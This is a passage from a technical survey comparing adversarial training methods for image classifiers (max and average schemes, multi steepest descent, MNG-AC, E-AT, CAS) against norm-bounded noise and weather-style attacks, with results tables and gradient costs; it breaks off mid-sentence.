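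Tramèr and Boneh trained on two unions of attacks for each dataset. On MNIST, the limits were 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. On CIFAR-10, they left out L2 and used limits of 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for L1. The spatial attack rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels. For testing, they ran the gradient attacks for 100 steps from many starting points, added attacks that need no gradients, and tried every small rotation and shift on a grid.

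Specialists supplied the reference. If robustness to one family cost nothing in another, a single model could match every specialist on its own family. Its average accuracy would then equal the mean of the specialists' figures. Its union accuracy could at best equal the lowest of them, and only if the errors overlapped as far as possible. The results, in per cent, were:

| Dataset and families | Union: max scheme | Union: average scheme | Union: specialist reference | Average: max scheme | Average: average scheme | Average: specialist reference |
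|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three norms | 52.4 | 49.9 | 71.8 | 63.4 | 63.0 | 80.5 |
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation | 83.8 | 82.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 66.2 | 64.1 | 62.5 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation | 65.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 76.8 |

Joint training beat every specialist on both scores, often by a wide margin. On the CIFAR-10 union with rotation, the L-infinity specialist scored 8.7% and the rotation specialist 0.0%. But no jointly trained model matched the specialist reference. Outside the three-norm MNIST test, the better joint scheme scored about 5 to 8 points below it on the union and 4 to 5 points below it on the average. Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model.

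The choice between the schemes mattered much less. The max scheme had the higher union accuracy in all four tests, as its objective would suggest, but also the higher average accuracy in three of them. The standard error is about 1.5 points at an accuracy near 60%, so no single gap is strong evidence. The results of the CIFAR-10 test with rotation do fit the theory, since the max model did better on noise, where both models were less accurate (69.6% versus 67.8%), and worse on rotation, where both were more accurate (75.2% versus 78.2%).

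On CIFAR-10, both schemes produced models with 100% training accuracy, so the networks had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images, but they still failed on attacked test images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may memorise images because they cannot learn features that withstand both attacks.

In the rotation test, the rotated images have black corners, which are easy to detect. A network could in principle act as a rotation specialist on images with black corners and as an L-infinity specialist otherwise, which would let it reach the reference for average accuracy. Training under the average scheme did not produce such a network, which Tramèr and Boneh take as a hint of a limitation in adversarial training. Heavy fog is also easy to tell from faint pixel noise, but that may not be enough for a network to learn to treat them separately.

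### Gradient masking on MNIST

The three-norm MNIST models did far worse than the rest relative to their specialists, with a union accuracy of about 50%. Gradient masking explains part of this. When a model masks its gradients, adversarial examples exist close to an image but the gradient doesn't usefully point towards them, so gradient-based attacks fail and the model looks robust when it isn't.

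On MNIST the cause is visible in the network's first layer. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of 0. Tramèr and Boneh found that the L-infinity specialist learns filters of the form

$$z = \max\big(0,\; a\,(x - 0.3)\big)$$

where x is the pixel's value and a is a positive number. An L-infinity attack limited to 0.3 can't push a black pixel past this threshold, so the filter removes the noise completely. An L1 attack with a budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, which gets through easily. But the filter's output stays at exactly 0 while the pixel goes from 0 to 0.3, so the gradient there is 0 as well. PGD gets no sign that brightening the pixel further would help.

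A gradient-free attack does not have this problem, because it only changes the input and checks which label the model returns. Maini and colleagues trained their own MNIST model against L-infinity attacks alone. It kept 61.8% accuracy under L1 PGD but 5.3% under the pointwise attack, which uses no gradients.

Gradient masking also keeps the training loss low. Tramèr and Boneh's model trained only on L-infinity attacks had a lower loss under gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than the models trained specifically on those attacks. Their jointly trained models learned the same thresholds, which explains why only gradient-free attacks exposed the weakness to L1 and L2 noise. Training on gradient-free attacks might prevent this, but those attacks take a lot of computation.

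Gradient masking is a particular problem for the max scheme. If the network masks its gradients for one attack family, that family's examples have low losses, so they are rarely the highest-loss examples and drop out of training, even though the network is still vulnerable to that family.

A similar failure appeared on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where an L1 specialist trained by Maini and colleagues kept 69.1% accuracy under the L1 PGD attack but only 8.4% under the pointwise attack. *Mind the box* (2021) later introduced a stronger L1 attack, whose steps stay within both the L1 limit and the valid range of pixel values, and used it to train a model that avoided this failure. Fog attacks also depend entirely on gradients. If a network learned to flatten the loss with respect to the fog settings, fog accuracy measured with PGD would be high, and a trainer using the max scheme would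 then mostly stop training on fog.

### Multi steepest descent: comparing families inside one attack

The max scheme runs each attack to the end and compares only the final losses. Maini and colleagues argued that each attack is therefore shortsighted, because it ignores the room that the other families offer. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, builds a single attack and compares the families at every step:

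1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. For each norm, take the step that suits that norm, then project the result onto that norm's allowed set.
3. Run the network on each candidate, keep the one with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

In symbols, with δ the current pixel change and v with subscript k the step for norm k:

$$\delta_k^{(t+1)} = \Pi_k\left(\delta^{(t)} + v_k(\delta^{(t)})\right), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_k^{(t+1)}} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta_k^{(t+1)}),\, y\big)$$

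Suppose the L-infinity, L2 and L1 candidates reach losses of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 after the first step. The attack keeps the L1 candidate, which has the highest loss, and computes the next step for all three norms from it. The final change lies in at least one of the three sets because the last step ends with a projection onto one of them. The trainer then updates the weights on this single perturbed copy, as in ordinary adversarial training.

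Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10 with this method and with both older schemes. The limits were 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1:

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max scheme | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average scheme | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
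| L-infinity specialist | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 specialist | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |

Union accuracy rose from 40.6% with the average scheme to 47.0%. This was only one point below the accuracy under L-infinity noise, so when the new model classified an image correctly under that noise, it almost always did so under the other attacks too. The model also beat the L2 specialist under L2 attack, 64.3% to 61.6%. Training on a related attack family can sometimes help, so a specialist's accuracy is a useful reference but not a strict upper limit.

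Maini and colleagues tuned the older schemes to get their best results, reducing the L2 limit in training to 0.3 although the test used 0.5. They could balance the attack families in multi steepest descent by changing the relative step sizes, but this made little difference to the older schemes. On MNIST, multi steepest descent reached 58.4% union accuracy, against 42.1% for the max scheme and 34.9% for the average scheme.

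### What later evaluations found

The lead over the older schemes shrank when Croce and Hein compared the methods on CIFAR-10 under equal conditions. Each run started from the same L-infinity specialist, a ResNet-18, and fine-tuned it for three epochs, which means that training continued briefly from the existing weights. The limits were 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The table gives means over five runs, with standard deviations for the union:

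| Fine-tuning method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 38.5% | 7.7% |
| Average scheme | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 52.9% | 40.6 ± 0.4% |
| Max scheme | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 52.8% | 42.2 ± 0.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 53.0% | 42.6 ± 0.2% |

Here multi steepest descent leads the max scheme by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. The max scheme beats the average scheme on the union by 1.6 points, the reverse of their order in the table by Maini and colleagues. All three have nearly the same average accuracy. A full training run may show differences that do not appear after three epochs of fine-tuning. Still, the max scheme's poor result in 2020 (34.9%) was probably due more to unstable training than to its objective, and starting from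 a robust model seems to remove most of the problem.

The evaluation method alone can change these figures by several points. One of Maini and colleagues' MNIST models had 65.2% union accuracy under a set of attacks similar to Tramèr and Boneh's, but 58.4% under a larger set with ten random restarts. That gap is larger than most of the differences between schemes.

### Whether multi steepest descent can include fog

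Multi steepest descent relies on the fact that every norm-bounded attack produces a change to the pixels, so the L1 attack can start from the L-infinity attack's result. Projecting onto another norm's set takes little compute. For L-infinity, the program only has to clip each pixel's change to the limit.

Fog breaks this arrangement in both directions. Suppose the attack has used fog for ten steps and brightened part of the sky by 0.3. To form an L-infinity candidate with a limit of 4/255, the projection would have to cut every pixel change to about 0.016 and so erase nearly all the fog. That candidate would almost certainly lose the comparison. Going the other way, the attack would need the fog settings that best reproduce a given pattern of noise:

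$$d^{*} = \arg\min_{\|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| A(x, d) - (x + \delta) \right\|_2$$

No simple formula solves this, so each step would need a search through the fog program. The result would also be of little use. Smooth fog cannot reproduce noise that changes sign from one pixel to the next, so the nearest match would often be almost no fog. Whichever family was ahead after the first few steps would tend to stay ahead.

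Tramèr and Boneh had already expected searches over sets that barely overlap, such as the L1 and L-infinity sets, to be difficult. Multi steepest descent worked on that pair, but the fog and faint-noise sets overlap even less and also lack a projection that is quick to compute.

One possible workaround is to keep separate settings for noise, fog and snow and compare their losses at every step. Each family would then sit at a different altered image and need its own gradient, so this amounts to the max scheme with more frequent comparisons. Its only advantage would be that it could drop a family early when its loss falls far behind. A more promising design would use multi steepest descent for the three norms, run fog and snow as separate attacks, and combine the losses with the max or average scheme. Putting noise on top of fog would avoid the projection problem, but it trains against mixtures,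 which lie outside the union. Maini and colleagues tested none of these variants.

### Learned weights between the two schemes

The max scheme gives one family a weight of 1 and the rest 0, while the average scheme gives every family 1/K. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, put both into one formula with adjustable weights. (This is a different group from the Wang, Wei and colleagues who developed CAS.) Their objective is

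$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{w}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k(\theta; x, y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(w_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2\right]$$

where the weights w cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The first sum rewards putting weight on the families with the highest losses. The second is a penalty for moving away from equal weights, and the constant γ sets its strength. As γ approaches 0 the objective turns into the max scheme, and as γ grows without limit it turns into the average scheme. The group returned to the idea in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2021), which gives the reason for the penalty: weights of 1 and 0 make learning unstable in practice.

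For fixed losses, the best weights have a simple form. As long as none of them would come out negative,

$$w_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{L_k - \bar{L}}{\gamma}$$

where L with a bar is the mean loss over the families. Image A in the earlier example had losses of 2.0 for noise, 0.4 for fog and 0.6 for snow, so the mean is 1.0. Its weights depend on γ as follows:

| γ | L-infinity | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
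| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Averaged over the three images, snow would get a weight of about 0.23 with γ = 4, compared with 0 under the max scheme and 0.33 under the average scheme. For image B, where fog produced only a slightly higher loss than noise, the weights would be 0.42 for fog and 0.39 for noise, so a small change in the losses would no longer switch the whole update from one family to the other.

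After each update of the network, the published algorithm runs several PGD steps, each of which adjusts the attacks and these weights together, instead of calculating the weights directly.

In the 2019 experiments on MNIST with L-infinity and L2 noise, learned weights did only slightly better than plain averaging, raising union accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4% for one network and from 84.3% to 84.8% for another. The weights behaved as intended, and when Wang, Zhang and colleagues enlarged the L2 attack, its weight increased. They note that neither learned weights nor averaging always gives the best result when one attack is much stronger than the other.

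The 2021 results look better. The supplement to *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* reports MNIST models trained on all three norms, with the same network and limits as Maini and colleagues. The model trained with learned weights reached 64.1% union accuracy, compared with 58.4% for the one trained with multi steepest descent. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 59.3% and 55.9%. The improvement came from L-infinity noise, where the learned-weights model was 74.4% accurate under AutoAttack and the other was 56.6% accurate. The learned-weights model was less accurate on L1 noise, by about 10 points, and on L2 noise, by about 4.

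This method uses only one loss per family, so a trainer could add fog and snow without changing the formula. Unlike multi steepest descent, it doesn't need a shared pixel change or a projection from one family to another. The trainer would still have to choose attack sizes carefully, because families with higher losses get more weight, and oversized noise would take weight away from fog as it does in the max scheme. The right γ also depends on how far apart the losses are. If training widened the gap between the noise and fog losses, a γ that at first gave weight to both could end up giving fog none.

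## Training on one attack per step

The max and average schemes attack every image in the batch with every family before each update. In an alternating scheme, the trainer picks one family, attacks the whole batch with it, and updates the weights on the result. Each update needs only one attack however many families there are, so it is practical to include fog, snow and many others. But each update reflects only one family, so the outcome depends on how the trainer chooses the family for each step.

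### Fixed order

The simplest way to choose the attack for each step is to cycle through the families, for example noise, fog, snow, then noise again. A family that matters more can appear more often. Croce and Hein report that simply alternating between L1 and L-infinity noise works well when training starts from random weights.

Cycling through many families works less well. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 21 families, either in a fixed order based on the families' importance or by random choice. On CIFAR-10, weighted average accuracy was almost the same, at 51.2% for the fixed order and 51.4% for random choice. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the fixed order reached 53.0% and random choice 55.9%. They suspect that the network overfits to the fixed sequence. Results varied less from run to run with the fixed order.

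The cycle through the attack families also has to be short. When Wang and colleagues trained on one family for three epochs before moving to the next, the accuracy losses across families outweighed the gains.

### Random choice

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, draw one attack family uniformly at random for each batch and call this stochastic adversarial training. They conjecture that training has to cover all the families, but not all at once.

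Random choice is closely related to the average scheme. Write g with subscript k for the batch's gradient under family k. If each of K families has probability 1/K, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_k[g_k] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k$$

which is exactly the average scheme's update. A single step may point elsewhere, but over many small steps the differences should largely cancel. If so, random choice should score about as well as the average scheme and, like it, fall behind the max scheme on the union. Three comparisons on CIFAR-10, all with L1, L2 and L-infinity noise only, fit this prediction:

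| Union accuracy | Random choice | Average scheme | Max scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues, full training | 35.0% | 34.1% | 39.7% |
| Croce and Hein, full training | 40.4% | 40.1% | 44.0% |
| Croce and Hein, three epochs of fine-tuning | 41.0% | 40.6% | 42.2% |

Random choice never compares the families' losses, so it cannot detect when the model is improving more slowly against one family than against the others. It also needs no shared projection, so adding fog requires no change to the method.

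### MNG-AC: random choice with learned noise

Madaan and colleagues add two parts to random choice and call the result MNG-AC (Meta Noise Generator with Adversarial Consistency). One is a small second network, the generator, which adds noise to clean images. The other is a penalty for giving different answers to different versions of the same image. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a family at random and attack the batch with it.
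2. Let the generator produce a noisy copy of each clean image, and project the copy onto the allowed set of the drawn family.
3. Make a trial update of the classifier on the noisy copies.
4. Adjust the generator so that the trial classifier has a lower loss on the attacked images.
5. Discard the trial update, generate fresh noise, and update the real classifier on the attacked images plus the penalty.

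Steps 3 and 4 train the generator to make noise that is useful for training. The noise doesn't have to fool the classifier or resemble any of the attacks.

The penalty compares the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels of the clean, attacked and noisy copies:

$$L_{\text{ac}} = \frac{1}{3}\Big(D(p^{\text{clean}}\,\|\,M) + D(p^{\text{adv}}\,\|\,M) + D(p^{\text{aug}}\,\|\,M)\Big)$$

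M is the mean of the three sets of probabilities, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean copy, 0.3 on the attacked copy and 0.8 on the noisy copy. The penalty is then about 0.16. Madaan and colleagues multiply it by 12, giving 1.9, compared with an ordinary loss of 1.2 on the attacked copy. Agreement between the copies can therefore influence the update more than the correct label does.

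They added the parts one at a time on CIFAR-10, using three norm-bounded families:

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 86.6% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 66.9% | 54.6% | 35.0% |
| With the penalty and plain random noise | 80.3% | 40.6% | 62.0% | 63.5% | 55.4% | 40.6% |
| With the penalty and learned noise (MNG-AC) | 81.7% | 41.4% | 65.2% | 65.4% | 57.2% | 41.4% |
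| Multi steepest descent | 82.7% | 43.5% | 54.3% | 63.1% | 53.6% | 42.7% |

The penalty produced most of the gain in union accuracy but also lowered clean accuracy by about six points. The learned noise mainly helped against L1 attacks. MNG-AC has the best average in the table, but multi steepest descent has the best union accuracy because it is stronger against L-infinity attacks, the family both methods handle worst.

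Fog has no quick projection, which is a problem for step 2 as it is for multi steepest descent. When Madaan and colleagues tested a spatial attack, they avoided this problem by projecting the attack onto an L2 limit. Including the spatial attack in training raised accuracy against it from 52.4% to 68.9% on CIFAR-10. The same projection would erase most fog, so a fog version would probably need a generator that outputs fog settings. The penalty would work unchanged, because it uses only the classifier's predictions.

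### E-AT: choosing by current error

E-AT (extreme norms adversarial training), the method of Croce and Hein, gives more training to the family that currently fools the model more often. It uses only L1 and L-infinity attacks. For each batch, the probability of choosing family p is

$$\pi_p = \frac{\text{err}_p}{\text{err}_1 + \text{err}_\infty}$$

where err is the running share of attacked training images that the model gets wrong, restarted at every epoch. The trainer measures it on batches that it has attacked anyway, so the rule needs no extra attacks.

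Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L-infinity specialist on CIFAR-10. Before fine-tuning, it was wrong on 51.9% of test images under L-infinity attack and 92.3% under L1 attack. At those error rates, the rule would choose L1 for 64% of batches. After three epochs, the error rates were 55.7% under L-infinity and 51.3% under L1, which would reduce the L1 share to 48%.

Unlike the max scheme, this rule gives a family with a moderate error a moderate share of training even when another family has a much higher error. But it can't distinguish a family that needs more training from one that no training could fix. If the fog were so strong that even people could not recognize the picture, its error would stay high and it would keep taking batches from the other families. Gradient masking would reduce a family's share of batches, as in the max scheme, because the masked family would show a low error.

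On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with E-AT gave a union accuracy of 42.2%, the same as the max scheme, compared with 41.0% for random choice over three norms. Full training gave 42.4% with E-AT, 40.4% with random choice and 44.0% with the max scheme. On ImageNet, one epoch of fine-tuning raised the union accuracy of an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7% with E-AT and to 19.4% with random choice.

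### Why L1 and L-infinity can cover L2

E-AT leaves out L2 attacks for a geometric reason, which is easiest to see with a linear classifier. Suppose it labels an image by the sign of a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights a, and the sum is currently a distance m on the correct side of zero. An L-infinity attack can lower the sum by at most ε∞‖a‖₁, an L1 attack by at most ε₁‖a‖∞, and an L2 attack by at most ε₂‖a‖₂. If the L1 and L-infinity attacks both fail, the first two amounts are below m. For any weights, ‖a‖₂ is at most the square root of ‖a‖₁‖a‖∞, so

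$$\varepsilon_2\|a\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon_2\sqrt{\|a\|_1\|a\|_\infty} \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon_2\, m}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}}$$

The L2 attack must therefore fail as long as ε₂ is no larger than √(ε₁ε∞). With the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 12 and 8/255, that is about 0.61, and the usual L2 limit is 0.5. (Croce and Hein print 0.6178, although their exact formula gives 0.614. Both are above 0.5.)

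Croce and Hein make the same point using the convex hull, the smallest set that contains both allowed sets and every straight line between their points. A linear classifier that is right on two sets is also right on their hull. The hull is needed because the largest L2 ball that fits inside the union of the L1 and L-infinity sets has a radius of only 0.22.

The argument is only a rule of thumb for deep networks, because they are not linear. Croce and Hein tested it by training with different pairs of limits whose product stayed constant, from 16/255 with 6 to 4/255 with 24. Across these pairs, the radius of the L2 ball inside the union grew from 0.13 to 0.44, while that of the ball inside the hull stayed at about 0.61. The models' L2 robustness hardly changed, as the hull argument predicts. The fully trained E-AT model also kept 66.4% accuracy under L2 attack without training on any L2 attacks,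 close to the L2 specialist's 68.7%.

### Whether a similar shortcut exists for fog

Fog lies outside this hull. Changes in the hull have an L1 norm of at most about 96, the most that L-infinity noise can reach on a CIFAR-10 image. Fog that brightens the image by 0.1 on average has an L1 norm of about 307, so the guarantee would not cover it even for a linear classifier.

Croce and Hein tested a larger E-AT model against adversarial fog, which it had not trained on. It kept 34.8% accuracy, while an ordinary model with no adversarial training kept 47.3%. Under adversarial snow, the E-AT model kept 33.4% and the ordinary model 3.9%, so training on the two norms can help with one kind of weather and not another.

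Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying $\ell_{\infty}$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, found another shortcut for norm-bounded attacks. They train on L-infinity attacks alone and add random noise, adjusting its strength at each pixel to match L2 attacks. This raised union accuracy over the three norms by 14 to 20 points on CIFAR-10. In their main experiments the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it almost never looks like smooth fog, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to protect against fog.

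The convex hull of several weather families would contain mixtures, such as the pixel-by-pixel average of a foggy and a snowy copy of the same image, but no new kinds of weather. A linear classifier that resists both fog and snow would also resist their mixtures, but a network is unlikely to behave linearly over such large changes. For now, a trainer who wants resistance to adversarial fog has to include fog in training.

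### CAS: attack choice as a bandit problem

Wang and colleagues do this with CAS (Calibrated Adversarial Sampling), which fine-tunes an adversarially trained model on all 21 of their attack families. These include attacks bounded by the three norms, attacks from Kang and colleagues' suite, such as fog, snow and blur, and a perceptual attack, which limits the change by a measure of how different two images look to people.

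With so many families, the trainer has to decide which should get more batches. Wang and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others to learn their payouts. Here each family is a machine, and the reward is the improvement in robustness after training on it for one batch.

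The reward for family v has two parts. The first measures progress on v itself:

$$R_v^{\text{self}} = -\,w_v\, b_v$$

The user sets the importance weight w. The slope b is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the loss under v over the most recent uses of v. A falling loss gives a negative slope and so a positive reward. With logarithms, a fall from 2.0 to 1.8 counts the same as one from 1.0 to 0.9, so families with large losses do not dominate.

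The second part estimates what training on v does to the other families:

$$R_v^{\text{trade-off}} = \sum_{k \neq v} w_k\, \frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}}\, \log\frac{L_k^{\text{previous}}}{L_k^{\text{latest}}}$$

For each other family k, the program compares the losses from the last two times k was used and divides the change among the families used in between. Here n_{v,k} is the number of times v was used in between.

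The two parts add up to R, which then goes into a score with a confidence bonus:

$$\tilde{R}_v = \exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}}, \qquad \pi_v = \frac{w_v\tilde{R}_v}{\sum_j w_j\tilde{R}_j}$$

N counts the uses of each family, starting from 1. The square root is the bonus, which is large for families with few uses, whose rewards are still uncertain. The constant α, which Wang and colleagues set to 10, controls how strongly the rewards affect the choice. CAS draws a family at random with the probabilities π, whereas many bandit methods take the option with the highest score.

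Finally, the trainer attacks the batch with the chosen family and updates on a mixture of two losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \beta\, L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) + (1-\beta)\, L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

With β = 8/9, the attacked copies count eight times as much as the unattacked ones, which are included to protect clean accuracy.

### One sampling decision with numbers

Take three families, L-infinity noise with a weight of 6 and fog and snow with a weight of 1 each. Suppose the first seven steps produced these losses (the numbers are invented):

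| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | noise | fog | noise | snow | noise | fog | snow |
| Loss | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The losses for noise and fog both fell 10% over four steps, so each has a slope of −0.026. After weighting, the self-reward is 0.158 for noise and 0.026 for fog. Snow has a self-reward of −0.032 because its loss rose.

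For the trade-off part, consider the two latest noise losses, 1.90 at step 3 and 1.80 at step 5. Only snow came in between, so it receives the whole improvement, 6 × log(1.90/1.80) = 0.324. The fog loss fell between steps 2 and 6, and noise receives two thirds of that gain and snow one third. The snow loss rose between steps 4 and 7, and noise and fog share the blame equally. The totals are:

| Family | Self | Trade-off | R | exp(10R) | Bonus | Probability |
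|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.158 | 0.023 | 0.181 | 6.09 | 1.07 | 59% |
| Fog | 0.026 | −0.048 | −0.021 | 0.81 | 1.24 | 3% |
| Snow | −0.032 | 0.360 | 0.328 | 26.5 | 1.24 | 38% |

The weights alone would have given noise a probability of 75% and fog and snow 12.5% each. Snow's probability tripled to 38% even though its loss got worse, because snow happened to come between two noise steps. But the noise loss may have fallen because of the noise training at step 3. If the program counted that step as part of the interval, snow's probability would be 12%.

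A real run has many more steps, so some of these chance effects average out. But the losses being compared also come from different batches of images, and an easy batch affects the reward in the same way as an improvement in the model. The trade-off reward is therefore a noisy estimate of one attack family's effect on another.

### The accuracy table

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each starting model for ten epochs. The CIFAR-100 and SVHN models had already undergone adversarial training against L2 noise. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each norm-bounded family has a weight of 6 and each of the others has a weight of 1. For SVHN, the weight of 6 goes to snow, fog and blur instead, to imitate a driving system for which weather matters most.

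One of the comparison methods, PCGrad, builds every attack at every step, like the average scheme. When the gradients of two families point in conflicting directions, it removes the conflicting component before combining them. The table shows means over five runs, in per cent:

| Dataset and measure | Start | Fixed order | Random choice | E-AT | Average scheme | PCGrad | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
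| CIFAR-10, clean | 82.90 | 82.92 | 84.62 | 83.56 | 84.56 | 84.44 | 85.26 |
| CIFAR-10, three norms | 31.13 | 53.95 | 53.81 | 52.86 | 53.47 | 53.78 | 52.91 |
| CIFAR-10, eighteen others | 35.88 | 48.51 | 49.00 | 50.14 | 49.46 | 50.36 | 50.67 |
| **CIFAR-10, weighted average** | 33.51 | 51.23 | 51.41 | 51.50 | 51.46 | 52.07 | 51.79 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 48.00 | 56.94 | 57.92 | 57.40 | 57.78 | 57.86 | 58.54 |
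| CIFAR-100, three norms | 19.03 | 28.75 | 28.69 | 28.60 | 28.56 | 29.87 | 29.23 |
| CIFAR-100, eighteen others | 14.19 | 25.48 | 26.36 | 26.65 | 26.29 | 26.46 | 26.75 |
| **CIFAR-100, weighted average** | 16.61 | 27.12 | 27.53 | 27.62 | 27.43 | 28.14 | 27.99 |
| SVHN, clean | 80.40 | 92.82 | 93.32 | 92.06 | 93.02 | 93.22 | 93.86 |
| SVHN, snow, fog and blur | 41.67 | 60.63 | 63.62 | 62.86 | 63.51 | 64.31 | 63.81 |
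| SVHN, eighteen others | 38.74 | 45.43 | 48.21 | 49.78 | 49.15 | 50.84 | 51.71 |
| **SVHN, weighted average** | 40.20 | 53.03 | 55.91 | 56.32 | 56.33 | 57.58 | 57.76 |

Any of these methods is much better than none. On CIFAR-10, they raise the weighted average from 33.5% to between 51.2% and 52.1%. The standard deviations of these averages are 0.15 to 0.40, so CAS's 0.38-point lead over random choice and PCGrad's 0.28-point lead over CAS are both weak evidence that one method is more accurate than another. CAS has similar accuracy to PCGrad and takes about a twentieth of the running time.

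SVHN is the exception, with CAS leading random choice by 1.85 points. Each has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the lead is hard to explain by chance variation between runs. It comes almost entirely from the eighteen families with low weights, where CAS is 3.5 points ahead. On the weather attacks (snow, fog and blur together), CAS scores 63.81% and random choice 63.62%.

The trade-off reward appears to produce nearly all of the gain. Without it, CAS's weighted averages fall to 51.42%, 27.54% and 55.77% on the three datasets, almost the same as with random choice. Removing the confidence bonus lowers them by less than 0.25 points on each dataset. The estimate of cross-family effects, though noisy, therefore seems to carry some useful information, at least on SVHN.

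CAS also has the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets, and the mixed loss may explain part of this. Giving unattacked images half the weight raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 86.02% and lowered the weighted average to 50.42%. If the other methods trained only on attacked images, some of CAS's lead comes from the mixed loss rather than the choice of attacks.

### What the averages leave open

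The main table doesn't report union accuracy or separate figures for fog and snow. On CIFAR-10, the union accuracy of CAS over all 21 families can't be higher than 50.67%, its average on the eighteen other families, because its accuracy on at least one of them must be at or below that average. It could be far lower, as with Dai and colleagues' L-infinity model, whose union accuracy was only 1.3%. CAS may avoid such a low score because it trains on every family it is tested on, but we can't tell from its averages.

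A more basic doubt is whether the semantic attacks were strong enough in the evaluation. Wang and colleagues name only AutoAttack, whose standard version does not search for fog, and they give no number of steps, restarts or random layouts for the semantic attacks. If the final test reran the attacks from training, the model had already learned to resist that search procedure, and a stronger search might find fog that causes errors. This doubt affects half of the weighted average on the CIFAR datasets and more than half on SVHN.

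The test may also have used few images. Every clean accuracy in the main table is a multiple of 0.02, as averaging five runs on 1,000 test images would produce. The published standard deviations measure variation between training runs, so they would not include the error from a small test set.

An earlier version of the work, *Generalizing Robustness from $\ell_p$ to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (2025), presents CAS as a way to handle unforeseen attacks. The main table cannot test that claim because it includes only attack families used in training.

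Wang and colleagues also ran CAS on MultiRobustBench, a public benchmark that tests models at several attack sizes, and compared it with leaderboard results for the same network types. CAS had a lower average score than E-AT on one network (51.9 versus 52.2) and than MNG-AC on a larger one (61.1 versus 63.5). So the small advantage of CAS over the simpler alternating schemes may not hold for a different set of attacks and sizes.

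## What the extra attacks cost in compute

Most of the compute in adversarial training goes into building the attacks. Each PGD step needs a gradient, which takes a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to find how the loss depends on the input. Updating the weights also takes a gradient. The number of gradients per batch is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how much compute a scheme needs.

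### Counting gradients

Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch, to update the model. Training a specialist with ten attack steps takes 11, because each attack step needs its own gradient. Kang and colleagues used ten steps for every family except elastic warping, for which they used 30 because its optimisation problem is harder.

With L-infinity, fog and snow attacks at ten steps each, the max scheme needs 30 gradients for the attacks and one for the update, because it keeps only one copy of each image. The average scheme updates on all three copies, so it needs 33. An alternating scheme attacks each batch with one family and needs 11, the same as training against a single family. If elastic warping is added as a fourth family, the alternating scheme needs 31 gradients for an elastic batch and 11 for any other, or 16 on average if all four families are equally likely.

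| Training | L-infinity, fog and snow | With elastic warping added |
|---|---|---|
| Max scheme | 31 | 61 |
| Average scheme | 33 | 64 |
| Alternating scheme | 11 | 16 |

For K families, let S with subscript k be the number of attack steps for family k, and π with subscript k the probability that an alternating scheme picks it. The gradients per batch are:

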